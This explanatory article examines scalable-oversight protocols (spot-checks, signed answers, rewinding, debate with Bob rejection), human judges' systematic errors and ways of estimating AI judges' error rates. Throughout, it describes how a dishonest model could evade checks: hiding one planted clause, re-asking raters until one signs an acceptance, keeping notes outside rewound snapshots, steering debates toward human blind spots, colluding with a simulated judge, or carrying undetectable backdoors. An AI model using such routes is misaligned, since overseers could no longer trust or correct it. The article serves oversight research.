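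In some procedures, one answer determines later questions. If the model misreports which country's law governs an agreement, for example, all the later questions may change. Chen and colleagues count this as one wrong answer, provided the model answers the new questions correctly, and a robust procedure must tolerate it. They also require robustness on every possible input, which a simple threshold cannot provide, because with between 9,400 and 9,599 passes, 100 changed answers could reverse the verdict. A later paper by some of the same researchers requires robustness only on the input at hand.

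Chen and colleagues also give a version that needs no cryptography and works against a model with unlimited computing power. In that version, the verifier's own computing time grows with the number of judgements, and the verifier needs more queries when the procedure has many rounds of follow-up questions.

### An overseer that is a polynomial

Another protocol in the same paper does not need robustness and uses only one query. It requires the overseer to be a low-degree polynomial that can also be evaluated at points that don't represent real questions.

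In a small example, three clauses have the code numbers 2, 4 and 6, and arithmetic is modulo 101 as before. The overseer passes the first and third clauses and rejects the second, and its answers follow the polynomial $P(z) = 1 + 76(z-2)(z-6)$. An honest model commits to the polynomial $G(i) = 2i$, which lists the questions, and the polynomial $F(i) = P(G(i)) = (i-2)^2$, which lists the answers 1, 0 and 1.

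To make all three clauses pass, a dishonest model commits to $F^*(i) = 1$ instead. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the model reveals that its polynomials equal 20 and 1 there. The verifier then asks the overseer "question 20". The answer is 64, not 1, so the model has lied. One query can expose a single lie because changing one answer changes the polynomial almost everywhere. Here the false polynomial agrees with the true one at only 2 of the 101 points, and with the much larger fields used in practice, the chance of picking such a point is negligible.

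A lawyer cannot play this role, because question 20 is no more a clause than $(5,7,3)$ was a version of the contract.

Some learned raters come closer to being low-degree polynomials. A reward model whose score was a weighted sum of a few features of the clause would be a polynomial of degree 1. But a cut-off that turns the score into a yes or no would destroy this structure, as would the many layers of a neural network. Each layer that multiplies its inputs can double the degree, so 30 such layers could produce a degree of over a billion. A developer who has the weights can also avoid the problem by treating the reward model as part of the program, which leaves no oracle to query.

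The formal definition is more restrictive still, because it uses a polynomial in one variable. A non-constant polynomial of degree $d$ equals 0 at no more than $d$ points and 1 at no more than $d$ points, so it can give yes-or-no answers to at most $2d$ questions. There are $2^n$ questions of $n$ bits, but the definition lets $d$ grow only as a power of $n$. If the definition is taken literally, an overseer that answers yes or no to long questions would qualify only if it always gave the same answer. This limit does not apply to polynomials in many variables, which the paper uses in its example of a web database. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards overseers that a simple machine learning model could imitate.

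### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues instead have the overseer digitally sign its answers. The signer marks a text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the mark. Nobody can produce a valid signature on a new text without the secret key. Here, each signature covers a question and its answer together.

The model runs the procedure and collects a signed answer to every question. It then proves that it holds a record in which the procedure outputs "pass" and every signature is valid. This claim again involves no oracles, so it has a short proof, and the verifier never has to question the overseer. The procedure does not need to be robust either, because a planted clause would need its own signed "yes", and an honest lawyer who spotted the problem would not provide one.

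Chiesa and colleagues designed the method for confidential data. For example, an employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records that a physician has to judge. They prove that unsigned answers cannot provide this privacy in general, however much time the verifier has, and that debate cannot either. For some computations, the verifier can check an answer only by asking the oracle a question that contains the secret. A signature lets the verifier check the answer without knowing the question.

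The method requires trust in the signer, who sees every question and must sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could sign for a database or a model, while physicians or laboratories would sign their own results.

The main drawback of using signatures for human judgement is cost. The model can't use its own predictions because they are unsigned, so reviewing 10,000 clauses takes 10,000 answers from lawyers, or £400,000 at £40 each. The verifier saves a lot of work, but the company still pays for every judgement unless it can reuse signed answers, perhaps for a standard clause that appears in many agreements. Signatures therefore suit overseers that are cheap to query, such as databases, much better than they suit people.

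A dishonest model can also exploit disagreement between raters. If 8 lawyers in 10 would reject clause 731, a model that asks ten of them separately has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one signed acceptance. It can then leave the other answers out of its record. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the overseer always gives the same answer to the same question. A company using real lawyers would need some way to stop the model from asking the same question more than once.

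### Rewinding the model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that whoever runs an AI model also controls its memory. The operator can save a snapshot of the model's state, ask a question, restore the snapshot and ask a different question, which the model answers with no memory of the first.

This replaces the hash function in the spot-checking protocol, whose purpose was to stop the model from adjusting its record to suit the verifier's questions. A model that has to reveal entry 731 cannot take into account that the verifier also asked for entry 212. Cross-examination uses the same kind of forgetting, but there a second model asks the questions. The protocol, which still requires robustness, runs as follows:

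1. The model runs the procedure, records every step and encodes the record with an error-correcting code.
2. The verifier asks for a few symbols of the encoded record, restoring the snapshot before each request. From these it checks that the record shows a valid run of the procedure, given the answers that the model recorded.
3. The verifier samples about 1.8/ε of the recorded answers and compares them with the overseer's.

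The code prevents the model from hiding a false step in a small part of a long record. The encodings of two different records differ in a substantial share of their positions, so the verifier can expose an invalid run by reading a few random symbols. But the code protects only the mechanical steps. A valid run can still contain a false prediction of a lawyer's answer, which the verifier can find only by asking a lawyer.

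The protocol needs no cryptography and works against a model with unlimited computing power. Its error probability is at most one-third, and repetition can reduce it. An honest model's work is proportional to the length of the procedure. After reading the procedure once, the verifier needs time that depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε.

Avoiding cryptography also makes the prover faster. Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, an existing proof system for computations without oracles, and their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the original. Part of the gain comes from a lower security requirement. With an ordinary short proof, a cheating prover can retry in private until an attempt works, but here it gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees.

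The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere the company does not rewind, such as in a file, a message to another system or a note in a shared database. An AI agent with tools and internet access would therefore need strict isolation during the check. A company that uses a model through another developer's interface cannot rely on rewinding, because it cannot know what that developer's machines keep.

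### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their overseer was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six of an image's nonzero pixels. It was right on 59.4 per cent of random six-pixel views. They modelled the classifier on the judge in Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 debate experiment.

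The computation runs the classifier on many random views of one image and reports whether it labels more than half of them as a given digit. Guan and colleagues used 50 images and increased the number of views from $2^8$ to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million). A few images did not have enough distinct views for the two largest sizes. The table gives median results for six of the ten sizes, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

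| Views | Verifier's queries | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{8}$ | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| $2^{16}$ | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| $2^{20}$ | 76 | 4.0 | 65 |
| $2^{22}$ | 76 | 1.2 | 61 |
| $2^{24}$ | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| $2^{26}$ | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

Across all ten sizes, the median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. Checking became more efficient than direct evaluation at about seven million views. The comparison favoured direct evaluation, which only had to look up answers that the classifier had already computed. If every query meant running a large model or paying a lawyer, checking would become more efficient at a much smaller size.

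The low query count depends on how robust these computations were. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, and at 0.31 the protocol's formula gives 77 queries. At 0.01, as in the supply agreements example, the same certainty would take 2,828 queries.

Guan and colleagues selected the first 50 images on which the 256-view computation accepted the correct digit with a robustness of at least 1/8. A robustness of 0.31 means that about 81 per cent of the views voted for the right digit, far above the classifier's overall accuracy. An image on which the classifier was right only 59.4 per cent of the time would have a robustness of about 0.09 and need 288 queries.

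They also point out that this task doesn't need a prover. The verifier could estimate a majority by sampling about as many views as it queries in the protocol. A prover becomes useful when the procedure does something more complicated with the answers or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the test did neither. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol runs and that its resource use grows as predicted, but it provides little evidence about human oversight. Unlike people, the classifier always gives the same answer to the same question. And if the classifier gave the same wrong digit for most views of an image, an honest prover could get that digit accepted.

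### When one clause decides

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement because people make mistakes, so a verdict that a few different answers would reverse is not very meaningful. The argument suits reviews of evidence, such as the earlier example in which two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. To overturn that majority, the answers for a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, so 2/ε is only about 12.

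The protocol suits contracts much less well, because robustness is hardest to obtain where a dishonest model has the most to gain from a single well-placed error. One clause that exposes the client to unlimited damages can matter more than all the others together. If all 10,000 clauses of a contract must pass, ε would have to be below 1/10,000 to exclude even one wrong answer. The protocol would then need more than 20,000 checks, while asking about every clause would take only 10,000. A rule that accepts the contract when 95 per cent of the clauses pass would be robust for most drafts, but it would also accept a draft with one planted clause.

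Chen and colleagues reply that redundancy may make many tasks robust. The company could rephrase each question, or put it to several people and take the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest model can concentrate its false answers on one clause. If the procedure takes $k$ votes on each of $N$ clauses, the model needs to falsify only about half the votes on the bad clause. As a fraction of all the votes, that is

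$$\frac{k/2}{kN} = \frac{1}{2N}$$

so 2/ε is about $4N$, however many votes the procedure takes. With 41 votes on each of 10,000 clauses, the verifier needs about 41,000 checks. That is a tenth of the 410,000 answers that a full vote would require, but four times as many as asking one lawyer about each clause. It also grows in proportion to the length of the contract, which is what the company was trying to avoid.

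The difficulty remains with broader questions. Suppose the procedure repeatedly asks whether a random half of the contract contains a bad clause, and rejects the draft if more than a quarter of the answers are yes. A single bad clause would change about half of the answers, so the procedure tolerates errors in almost a quarter of them, and about eight checks are enough. But each check requires a lawyer to read 5,000 clauses, so eight checks take 40,000 clause readings, again four for each clause in the contract.

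These calculations cover only two simple kinds of redundancy, and a better one may exist. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise the idea and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

Redundancy also depends on the overseer's errors differing from one another. A robust computation can tolerate a small amount of persistent error. If lawyers are wrong on 0.4 per cent of the questions and the model can give false answers undetected on another 1 per cent, the verdict is still right as long as the procedure tolerates 1.4 per cent. But voting cannot correct a mistake that all the lawyers share about the clause that matters, and the same lawyers will confirm it in the spot-checks. Rephrasing the question helps only if the new wording avoids the mistake.

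How often a persistent error occurs also depends on who chooses the questions. A misreading that affects 0.4 per cent of ordinary clauses could affect far more of the clauses in a contract drafted by a model that has learned to exploit it.

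## Fixed errors in unknown places

Spot-checks and debates both treat the lawyers' answers as correct, so neither can expose the lawyers' own mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) examines what a protocol can still guarantee if people are consistently wrong about some questions and nobody knows which.

In the basic oracle model, the overseer is right by definition, so human error can only be defined against an outside standard. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, an agenda for research on human supervision, assumes that each model output has a true quality that people could in theory know, even if they cannot see it yet. On that assumption, a lawyer's verdict on clause 731 is a claim about how the clause will affect the client, and the claim may be false.

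Irving writes the human overseer as a stochastic oracle $H$ and proposes the following assumption, which he calls claim G:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[H \text{ is wrong about } x\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions, and people are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of the questions drawn from it. The wrong answers may all concern one topic and err in the same direction. Errors in known places call for other remedies. For example, a company that knows its lawyers misread penalty clauses can send those clauses to a specialist.

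### Two claims behind a safe verdict

Let $M$ be the full checking procedure, which asks a lawyer about every clause. A company that relies on a debate about $M$ is relying on two separate claims:

- Running $M$ in full, with these lawyers, would give a safe result.
- The debate reaches the same result as $M$ while skipping most of the work.

The debate theorems concern only the second claim. Suppose every lawyer wrongly believes that a certain penalty clause is harmless. $M$ runs a query on each of the 1,000 clauses and approves the contract. A debate that reproduces $M$'s result perfectly also approves it, with one query instead of 1,000.

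Irving points out that the first claim is demanding, because $M$ has to overcome both random noise and persistent errors. He thinks it is more realistic to start with a weaker procedure $N$, which would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but isn't safe with real people. One remedy is to build a more robust $M$ from $N$, for example by also asking what the client would owe if delivery came a year late. The other is to keep $N$ and change the debate.

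### Letting the critic rewrite answers

Irving's new debate rule gives the critic, B, a limited right to overrule people. Before the argument starts, B chooses a classifier $R$ that marks every possible question as rejected (1) or not (0). If the debate later puts a rejected question to $H$, B may replace the answer with any other. The only restriction is a budget:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[R(x)=1\big] \le \varepsilon$$

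He calls the rule *Bob rejection*, after his name for the critic.

Claim G explains the size of the budget a model has for overruling the lawyers. If A defends a contract with a bad penalty clause that every lawyer would pass, B can reject exactly the questions that $H$ gets wrong and supply the right answers, and only B has to know where those errors are. The questions make up at most an ε-fraction of $\mu$, so B stays within the budget and A loses, as it should.

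B can also use this right against a sound contract. Take the earlier review of 10,000 clauses, where 9,700 pass and the standard requires 9,500. If $\mu$ is uniform over those clauses and ε is 1 per cent, B can turn 100 passes into failures, and A still wins with 9,600. If every clause had to pass, B could win by rejecting a single question. According to Irving, when both models have unlimited computing power, A can win if and only if it has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. A's defeat therefore doesn't show that the contract is bad, because a sound contract may have no such argument.

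An honest argument may have to survive twice as many errors. B can leave alone the lawyers' own mistakes that hurt A, on up to an ε-fraction of questions, and then falsify the answers to another ε-fraction that the lawyers would have got right.

The rule also has a practical problem, because B cannot write $R$ down. For questions of $l$ bits, a full list would have $2^l$ entries, far more than a debate has room for. Irving's solution borrows the forgetting trick from cross-examination:

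1. The debate starts with a question $x$.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of B, called Cliff. To learn whether $R$ rejects a question, it restores the snapshot and asks Cliff.
3. The verifier draws sample questions from $\mu$ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many of them.
4. A and B debate, and B can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Since Cliff starts afresh each time, its decision on one question cannot depend on the others. This fails if the model can keep notes outside the snapshot, as Guan and colleagues warn about rewinding in general. The check in step 3 uses no human judgement. With ε at 1 per cent, 1,000 samples should produce about 10 rejections, whereas a Cliff that rejected 5 per cent of questions would produce about 50. A and B both continue from Cliff's state, so A can anticipate the rejections and try to build its argument on other questions.

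The difficulty is that Cliff must work out which answers to reject before the debate begins. Irving would like to build Cliff gradually as the argument proceeds, but isn't sure how. Different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, so the verifier cannot simply give each branch its own share of the budget. Irving is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. B could then reject only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently, and the questions humans get wrong might be too irregular for that.

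### Everyday questions and the questions debaters choose

The guarantee means little until someone specifies $\mu$. Irving considers two kinds of distribution for $\mu$. A *natural distribution* covers the questions that people normally receive, such as those that clients send to a law firm. The *induced distribution* covers the questions that reach people at the end of debates, once the debaters have learned through training to play well.

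Suppose lawyers are wrong on 1 per cent of everyday questions, and the ones they get wrong are all about penalty clauses with a particular wording. A debater defending a false claim gains by steering the argument towards one of these questions, so training may make them more common. If each becomes 50 times as likely to reach a lawyer, the error rate rises to $50 \times 1\% = 50\%$, even though the lawyers are as competent as before.

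The phrase "50 times as often" can also describe a milder change. If the debaters raise bad questions 50 times as often and good ones as often as before, there will be 500 bad questions for every 990 good ones, and the error rate will be about 34 per cent.

More generally, if no question is more than $c$ times as likely under the induced distribution as under the natural one, the error rate is at most $c\varepsilon$. The debate protocols put no limit on $c$. Irving worries that most of the debaters' questions could fall within the ε-fraction that people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure will similarly concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

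Bob rejection still requires a choice between the two distributions. If the verifier measures the budget against everyday questions, B can reject all the bad ones even when they make up half of the debate. But B can also reject every question about an unusual contract, since such questions are rare in everyday practice, and an honest A then has little chance of winning. Measuring against the induced distribution limits B to rejecting 1 per cent of the questions that come up in debates. This gives A a fair chance, but claim G now has to hold for questions that training has selected, perhaps because people get them wrong. The induced version is therefore more useful but harder to believe than the everyday one.

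One practical advantage of the induced distribution is that developers can always sample it by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural distribution at all. Claim G is still an assumption for both distributions.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a stricter condition for a protocol in which a single model answers a person's questions. Because the model's answers can steer what the person asks next, each check's chance of passing a false claim must be bounded after every possible dialogue history, not just on average over typical conversations. Steering cannot break such a bound, but establishing it requires considering even the strangest conversations.

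### Two meanings of ε

Chen and colleagues also use ε for a fraction of wrong answers, but they measure it over the answers in one computation, so 1 per cent of 1,000 queries is 10 wrong answers. Under a broad $\mu$, the same 1 per cent can include every query in the computation. If $\mu$ is uniform over a million everyday legal questions, B may reject 10,000 of them, and those could include all 1,000 clauses of a contract.

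Repeated questions also count differently. When a procedure asks 41 lawyers about one clause, Chen and colleagues count 41 answers, so reversing a unanimous vote means changing 21 of them. Under $\mu$ the 41 queries are a single question, so one persistent error can make the vote wrong.

For a procedure that never repeats a question, the two measures agree if $\mu$ picks at random from the questions in that one computation. But in the spot-checking protocols, ε limits how many false answers a model can hide, and the verifier enforces that limit by asking lawyers. Claim G is about the lawyers themselves, so asking them again cannot enforce it.

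### The halting-oracle objection

In a comment under Irving's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asked what kinds of question have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors. His analogy suggests there may be few. In it, the human is replaced by a *halting oracle*, which always correctly reports whether a given program will eventually stop. The debate is about whether a program $T$ stops, and $\mu$ is uniform over all programs.

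If A cannot prove the answer itself, it needs the oracle's answers about $T$ or related programs. B can reject all of these answers, because they cover a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Even a million related programs make up less than one in $10^{24}$ of all 100-bit programs. A therefore loses even though its claim is true and the oracle never makes a mistake.

Wei Dai asked whether B gets to choose the classifier after seeing the question. It does in the snapshot version, because the debate starts with the question and the verifier takes the snapshot afterwards. Taking the snapshot before the question would weaken the attack without stopping B from rejecting the real errors, which are the same whatever the debate is about. But B would have to work out in advance where people make mistakes on every subject, which is even harder than what Cliff already has to do under the protocol.

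Irving replied to Wei Dai's comment but did not address the analogy, which seems to be a serious problem for any broad $\mu$. The questions about one contract are a tiny share of all legal questions, however much independent evidence A has. Restricting $\mu$ to questions about that contract gives B a tight budget, but Claim G then has to hold for each contract separately, including one that a model drafted to exploit the lawyers' mistakes.

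If $\mu$ is narrow enough, we can say which arguments survive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which A breaks a claim into subclaims, and B either picks one to pursue or shows that the breakdown is too sensitive to errors, in which case A loses. In the paper's example, the claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose the claim is false but A lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. As in the earlier drug example, at least a quarter of those listings must be wrong, so B has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one by picking a listed paper at random. If A instead lists exactly 50 papers, a single false listing could be enough to make the claim look true, and B's chance of finding it may be only 1 in 50.

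Li and colleagues call the reciprocal of this probability the *fractional block sensitivity*, $\rho$, and show that a limit on $\rho$ is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. In an argument with $d$ levels, B finds a false subclaim at the bottom with probability at least $1/\rho^{d}$.

Human errors can therefore overturn a sound argument of this kind only if they affect at least a fraction $1/\rho^{d}$ of the bottom-level questions, weighted by how often B's sampling would reach them. With $\rho=4$, that is 25 per cent for one level of subclaims but only about 0.1 per cent for five, so a small share of errors can overturn a deep argument even if it is well supported. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of $\rho^{d}$ queries to find the flaw. Using fewer would require some knowledge of how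 people judge.

### Estimating ε without an answer key

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could decide what ε is. Many of the questions that people would have to judge have no true answers to compare theirs with.

Irving first suggested having teams with more expertise and more time answer some of the questions. A company could draw 299 questions from $\mu$ and compare its lawyers' usual answers with those of an expert panel. If the two agreed every time, the company could be 95 per cent confident that they differ on less than 1 per cent of $\mu$. The test would not reveal mistakes that the panel shares with the lawyers. It also requires knowing $\mu$, which Irving admits is hard. If $\mu$ is the induced distribution, the company would have to repeat the test as training changed the debaters' questions.

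Irving's other suggestion was to set ε as high as possible while keeping the system competitive. The developer would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing". The method finds the error rate that the system's arguments can tolerate, but people may make errors more often than that. If the arguments can tolerate errors on 2 per cent of questions and people are wrong on 3 per cent, the developer will still settle on a figure near 2 per cent.

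Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought human error needs a much more complex theory, because some errors are mostly random while manipulation can push people in a predictable direction. Claim G allows errors in any direction, as long as they stay within the ε-fraction. But a debater that learns to manipulate people will raise more of the questions that people get wrong, so an ε measured on everyday questions will no longer apply.

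### The debate safety case

A *safety case* gives the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that is trained by debate and does AI research inside a company. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", meaning that people, or a model that simulates them, reward correct answers reliably enough over the relevant distribution of questions that judges receive. In debate, that distribution includes whatever questions the debaters choose.

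The sketch keeps the two claims about $M$ apart. It calls for a proof that the debate gives the same outputs as a slightly perturbed $M$, and then for a separate argument that such outputs are true for most tasks. Human input belongs to the second part, where the developer has to show two things:

- People's systematic error is bounded relative to reality.
- The simulated judge's systematic error is bounded relative to the people it simulates.

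The two bounds add together, so if people are wrong on 1 per cent of questions and the simulation differs from them on another 2 per cent, its answers could be wrong on 3 per cent. UK AISI is less concerned about random errors, which it expects to cancel out over training.

The sketch suggests using evidence from trial debates to bound the rate of human error. In fields such as mathematics, researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers, though the results may not carry over to fields without them. In those fields, researchers can at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, but unknown biases could remain. The sketch also notes that it is hard to say how low the error rate must be.

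The main worry about the simulated judge is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. UK AISI suggests testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but leaves open whether this approach would work for a sufficiently capable model.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed testing debate with people as both debaters and judges, so that the limits of the models of the day would not hold the research back. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and model judges on debates about 10 scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people to correct themselves, but its effect on the models was uneven. In one setting it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 per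 cent, although the second change was not statistically significant. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will respond to a debate as people do. Ten topics are also far too few to establish that people are wrong on, say, at most 1 per cent of the questions that trained debaters would raise.

In an online discussion of the safety case, one of its authors, writing as marie db, argued that debate should produce good human input on more questions than direct supervision does. A judge in a recursive debate evaluates only one subclaim, and a small question is probably easier than a large one. This is an advantage, but the debaters choose the subclaim on which they are most likely to win, so the induced distribution can drift towards people's mistakes.

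UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the safety case. The sketch reduces the demands on that input by excluding questions that involve value judgements and covering only settings where a few bad actions could not cause a catastrophe. It also suggests letting debaters block the kinds of claim people tend to get wrong, much as Bob rejection does. AISI lists this as an open problem for prover-estimator debate, where it is unclear whether the estimator could have this power.

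## What an overseer's answers can and cannot reveal about it

Both claim G and the debate safety case require an estimate of how often a judge is wrong. If the developer can only ask the judge questions, that estimate has to come from the answers. A few hundred questions are enough to learn some things about a judge, but other things can't be settled by any number of questions.

### Questions with known answers

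The simplest method is to ask questions that already have reliable answers. Suppose a company tests a judge on 300 clauses that courts have already ruled on, and the judge gets all of them right. As in the earlier comparison with an expert panel, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the judge's error rate is below about 1 per cent, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. In general, after $n$ checks without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is roughly $3/n$, a rule that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Three errors in the 300 would raise the bound to about 2.6 per cent. To show that the judge errs less than once in 10,000 questions, the company would need about 30,000 checks without an error.

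A low error rate can also be less impressive than it looks. If 90 per cent of clauses are sound, a judge that passes everything is right 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement with the correct verdicts, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges in *Reliability without Validity* and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices in 84.9 per cent of the cases where the people had a preference. Its kappa was only 0.511, the highest of the 21 models.

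A developer who knows how often a judge passes good work, and how often it passes bad work, can correct the judge's totals with the same arithmetic as for a noisy grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these two rates from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the model have judged. Suppose the judge passes 90 per cent of good clauses and 20 per cent of bad ones, and passes 83 per cent of the clauses in a new batch. The share of good clauses in that batch is then $(0.83-0.2)/(0.9-0.2)$, or 90 per cent.

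This correction can fail without warning. Suppose training has taught the policy to write bad clauses that the judge passes half the time. If the judge passes 83 per cent of a batch, only 82.5 per cent of the clauses are now good, but the developer sees the same pass rate as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its diagnostics would not detect this kind of mismatch between the calibration set and the answers under test.

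The "known" answers may also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the test then measures agreement with the people who supplied them. It gives a correction for human error, which requires knowing the human error rates and assuming that the judge and the people err independently. Suppose the judge and the people are each wrong on 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions. They will disagree on 9.5 per cent of questions if their errors are independent. But if they are wrong on the same questions, they will never disagree, and the judge will appear perfect.

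### Contradictions

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can still look for contradictions. If an overseer says that clause 731 caps the client's liability at £1 million, and later says that the client could owe £2 million under the same clause, at least one answer is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes such tests for models whose decisions people cannot check directly. The tests can reveal mistakes, but proving that a model never contradicts itself is usually infeasible.

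Contradictions between an overseer's answers give a lower bound on its error rate. If it contradicts itself on 10 per cent of the question pairs it is asked, at least 5 per cent of its answers are wrong. Contradictions do not give an upper bound, because two compatible answers can both be wrong.

The easiest way to test an overseer is to repeat a question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared the verdicts of language-model judges with their majority verdicts over 50 trials. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial majority with 95 per cent probability. This measures how many trials it takes to find a judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

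Another test swaps the order of the two answers. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly repeatable, with test–retest reliability above 0.95, but favoured one position. Across both orders, an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, and these two models were off by 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but the developer could learn nothing about quality from its choices.

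A developer can also look for cycles, in which a judge prefers draft A to B, B to C and C to A. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures the share of groups of answers that contain a cycle. Ten drafts require 45 comparisons and form 120 groups of three. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce cycles in about a quarter of these groups, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on three drafts are circular.

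Random noise can produce cycles even if the judge has a coherent hidden score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three drafts spaced one point apart form a cycle about 13 per cent of the time, but drafts spaced three points apart do so less than 0.5 per cent of the time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4-Turbo, whose preferences were generally more circular when the models being compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were more circular than GPT-4-Turbo's, and stayed fairly constant in circularity regardless of the difference in quality.

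A high rate of contradiction may mean only that the drafts were hard to tell apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for ranking, so the overall rate is a poor measure of a judge's quality. A developer can reduce the problem by repeating each comparison and looking for cycles in the majority verdicts.

### Consistent and wrong

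A judge can pass all of these consistency tests and still make persistent errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often consistent answers are wrong. They put 200 questions from each of four financial datasets, including professional examinations, to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also asked altered versions of the questions, for example with the options reordered, the wording changed or irrelevant text added. In the table, an answer counts as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for agreement across the versions.

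| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistency was a useful warning sign, since inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But about 90 per cent of all answers were consistent, and these included 60 per cent of the errors. In 77.7 per cent of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Discarding the inconsistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent, and asking again would expose few of the remaining errors.

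Checking the answers against a different model's would also miss many of these consistent errors. The two models shared 159 of them, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes were independent. Hard questions may explain some of the overlap, but the second model's answer would still be wrong, whatever the cause. The experiment tested models answering finance questions, so the exact proportions may not apply to models that judge other models' work.

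Some judges are consistent because they miss changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges with two kinds of edit, one that should leave the verdict alone and one that should change it. The stable judges scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. In a contract, changing "the supplier shall deliver" to "the supplier may deliver" removes an obligation, and a judge that passes both versions has probably missed it. A company can cheaply produce questions with known answers by planting such flaws, but only for flaws that someone thinks of planting.

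### Exceptions too rare to find

Suppose a judge is right about every clause except one. If a clause is a string of $n$ bits, there are $2^n$ candidates for the exception, and finding it can take $2^n - 1$ membership queries. Angluin proves this with an *adversary argument*, in which an opponent answers the queries without choosing the exception in advance. As long as at least two candidates remain, the opponent says that the queried clause is not the exception. Each query then eliminates only one candidate, and the answers so far are consistent with every remaining candidate.

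For $n = 100$, which is about a dozen characters of text, that is more than $10^{30}$ queries. A billion queries per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 0.03 per cent of them. Choosing the queries more cleverly does not help, because the other answers contain no clue about where the exception is.

An approximate answer is much easier to get. Angluin also shows that a number of random examples proportional to $n$ is enough to find a rule that is probably almost right, meaning it fails on only a small share of questions drawn from the same distribution. The rule can still miss the exception, but only if that question rarely comes up.

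As with the penalty clauses earlier, training can make a rare question common. A policy that searched at random would be no better than the developer at finding one clause among $2^{100}$, but people's blind spots usually cover many similar questions. Suppose a lawyer approves any clause containing a certain obsolete phrase, which appears in one everyday clause in a million. Ten thousand random checks would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a clause. A policy trained on old contracts could produce the phrase much sooner, and training would then reinforce it.

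Someone may also deliberately hide an exception in a learned judge. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a classifier can give it hidden behaviour that no efficient test based on queries alone can detect, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that if the hidden behaviour enters only through the labels in the training data, a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. A developer who can only query the judge cannot use this defence because it requires the weights.

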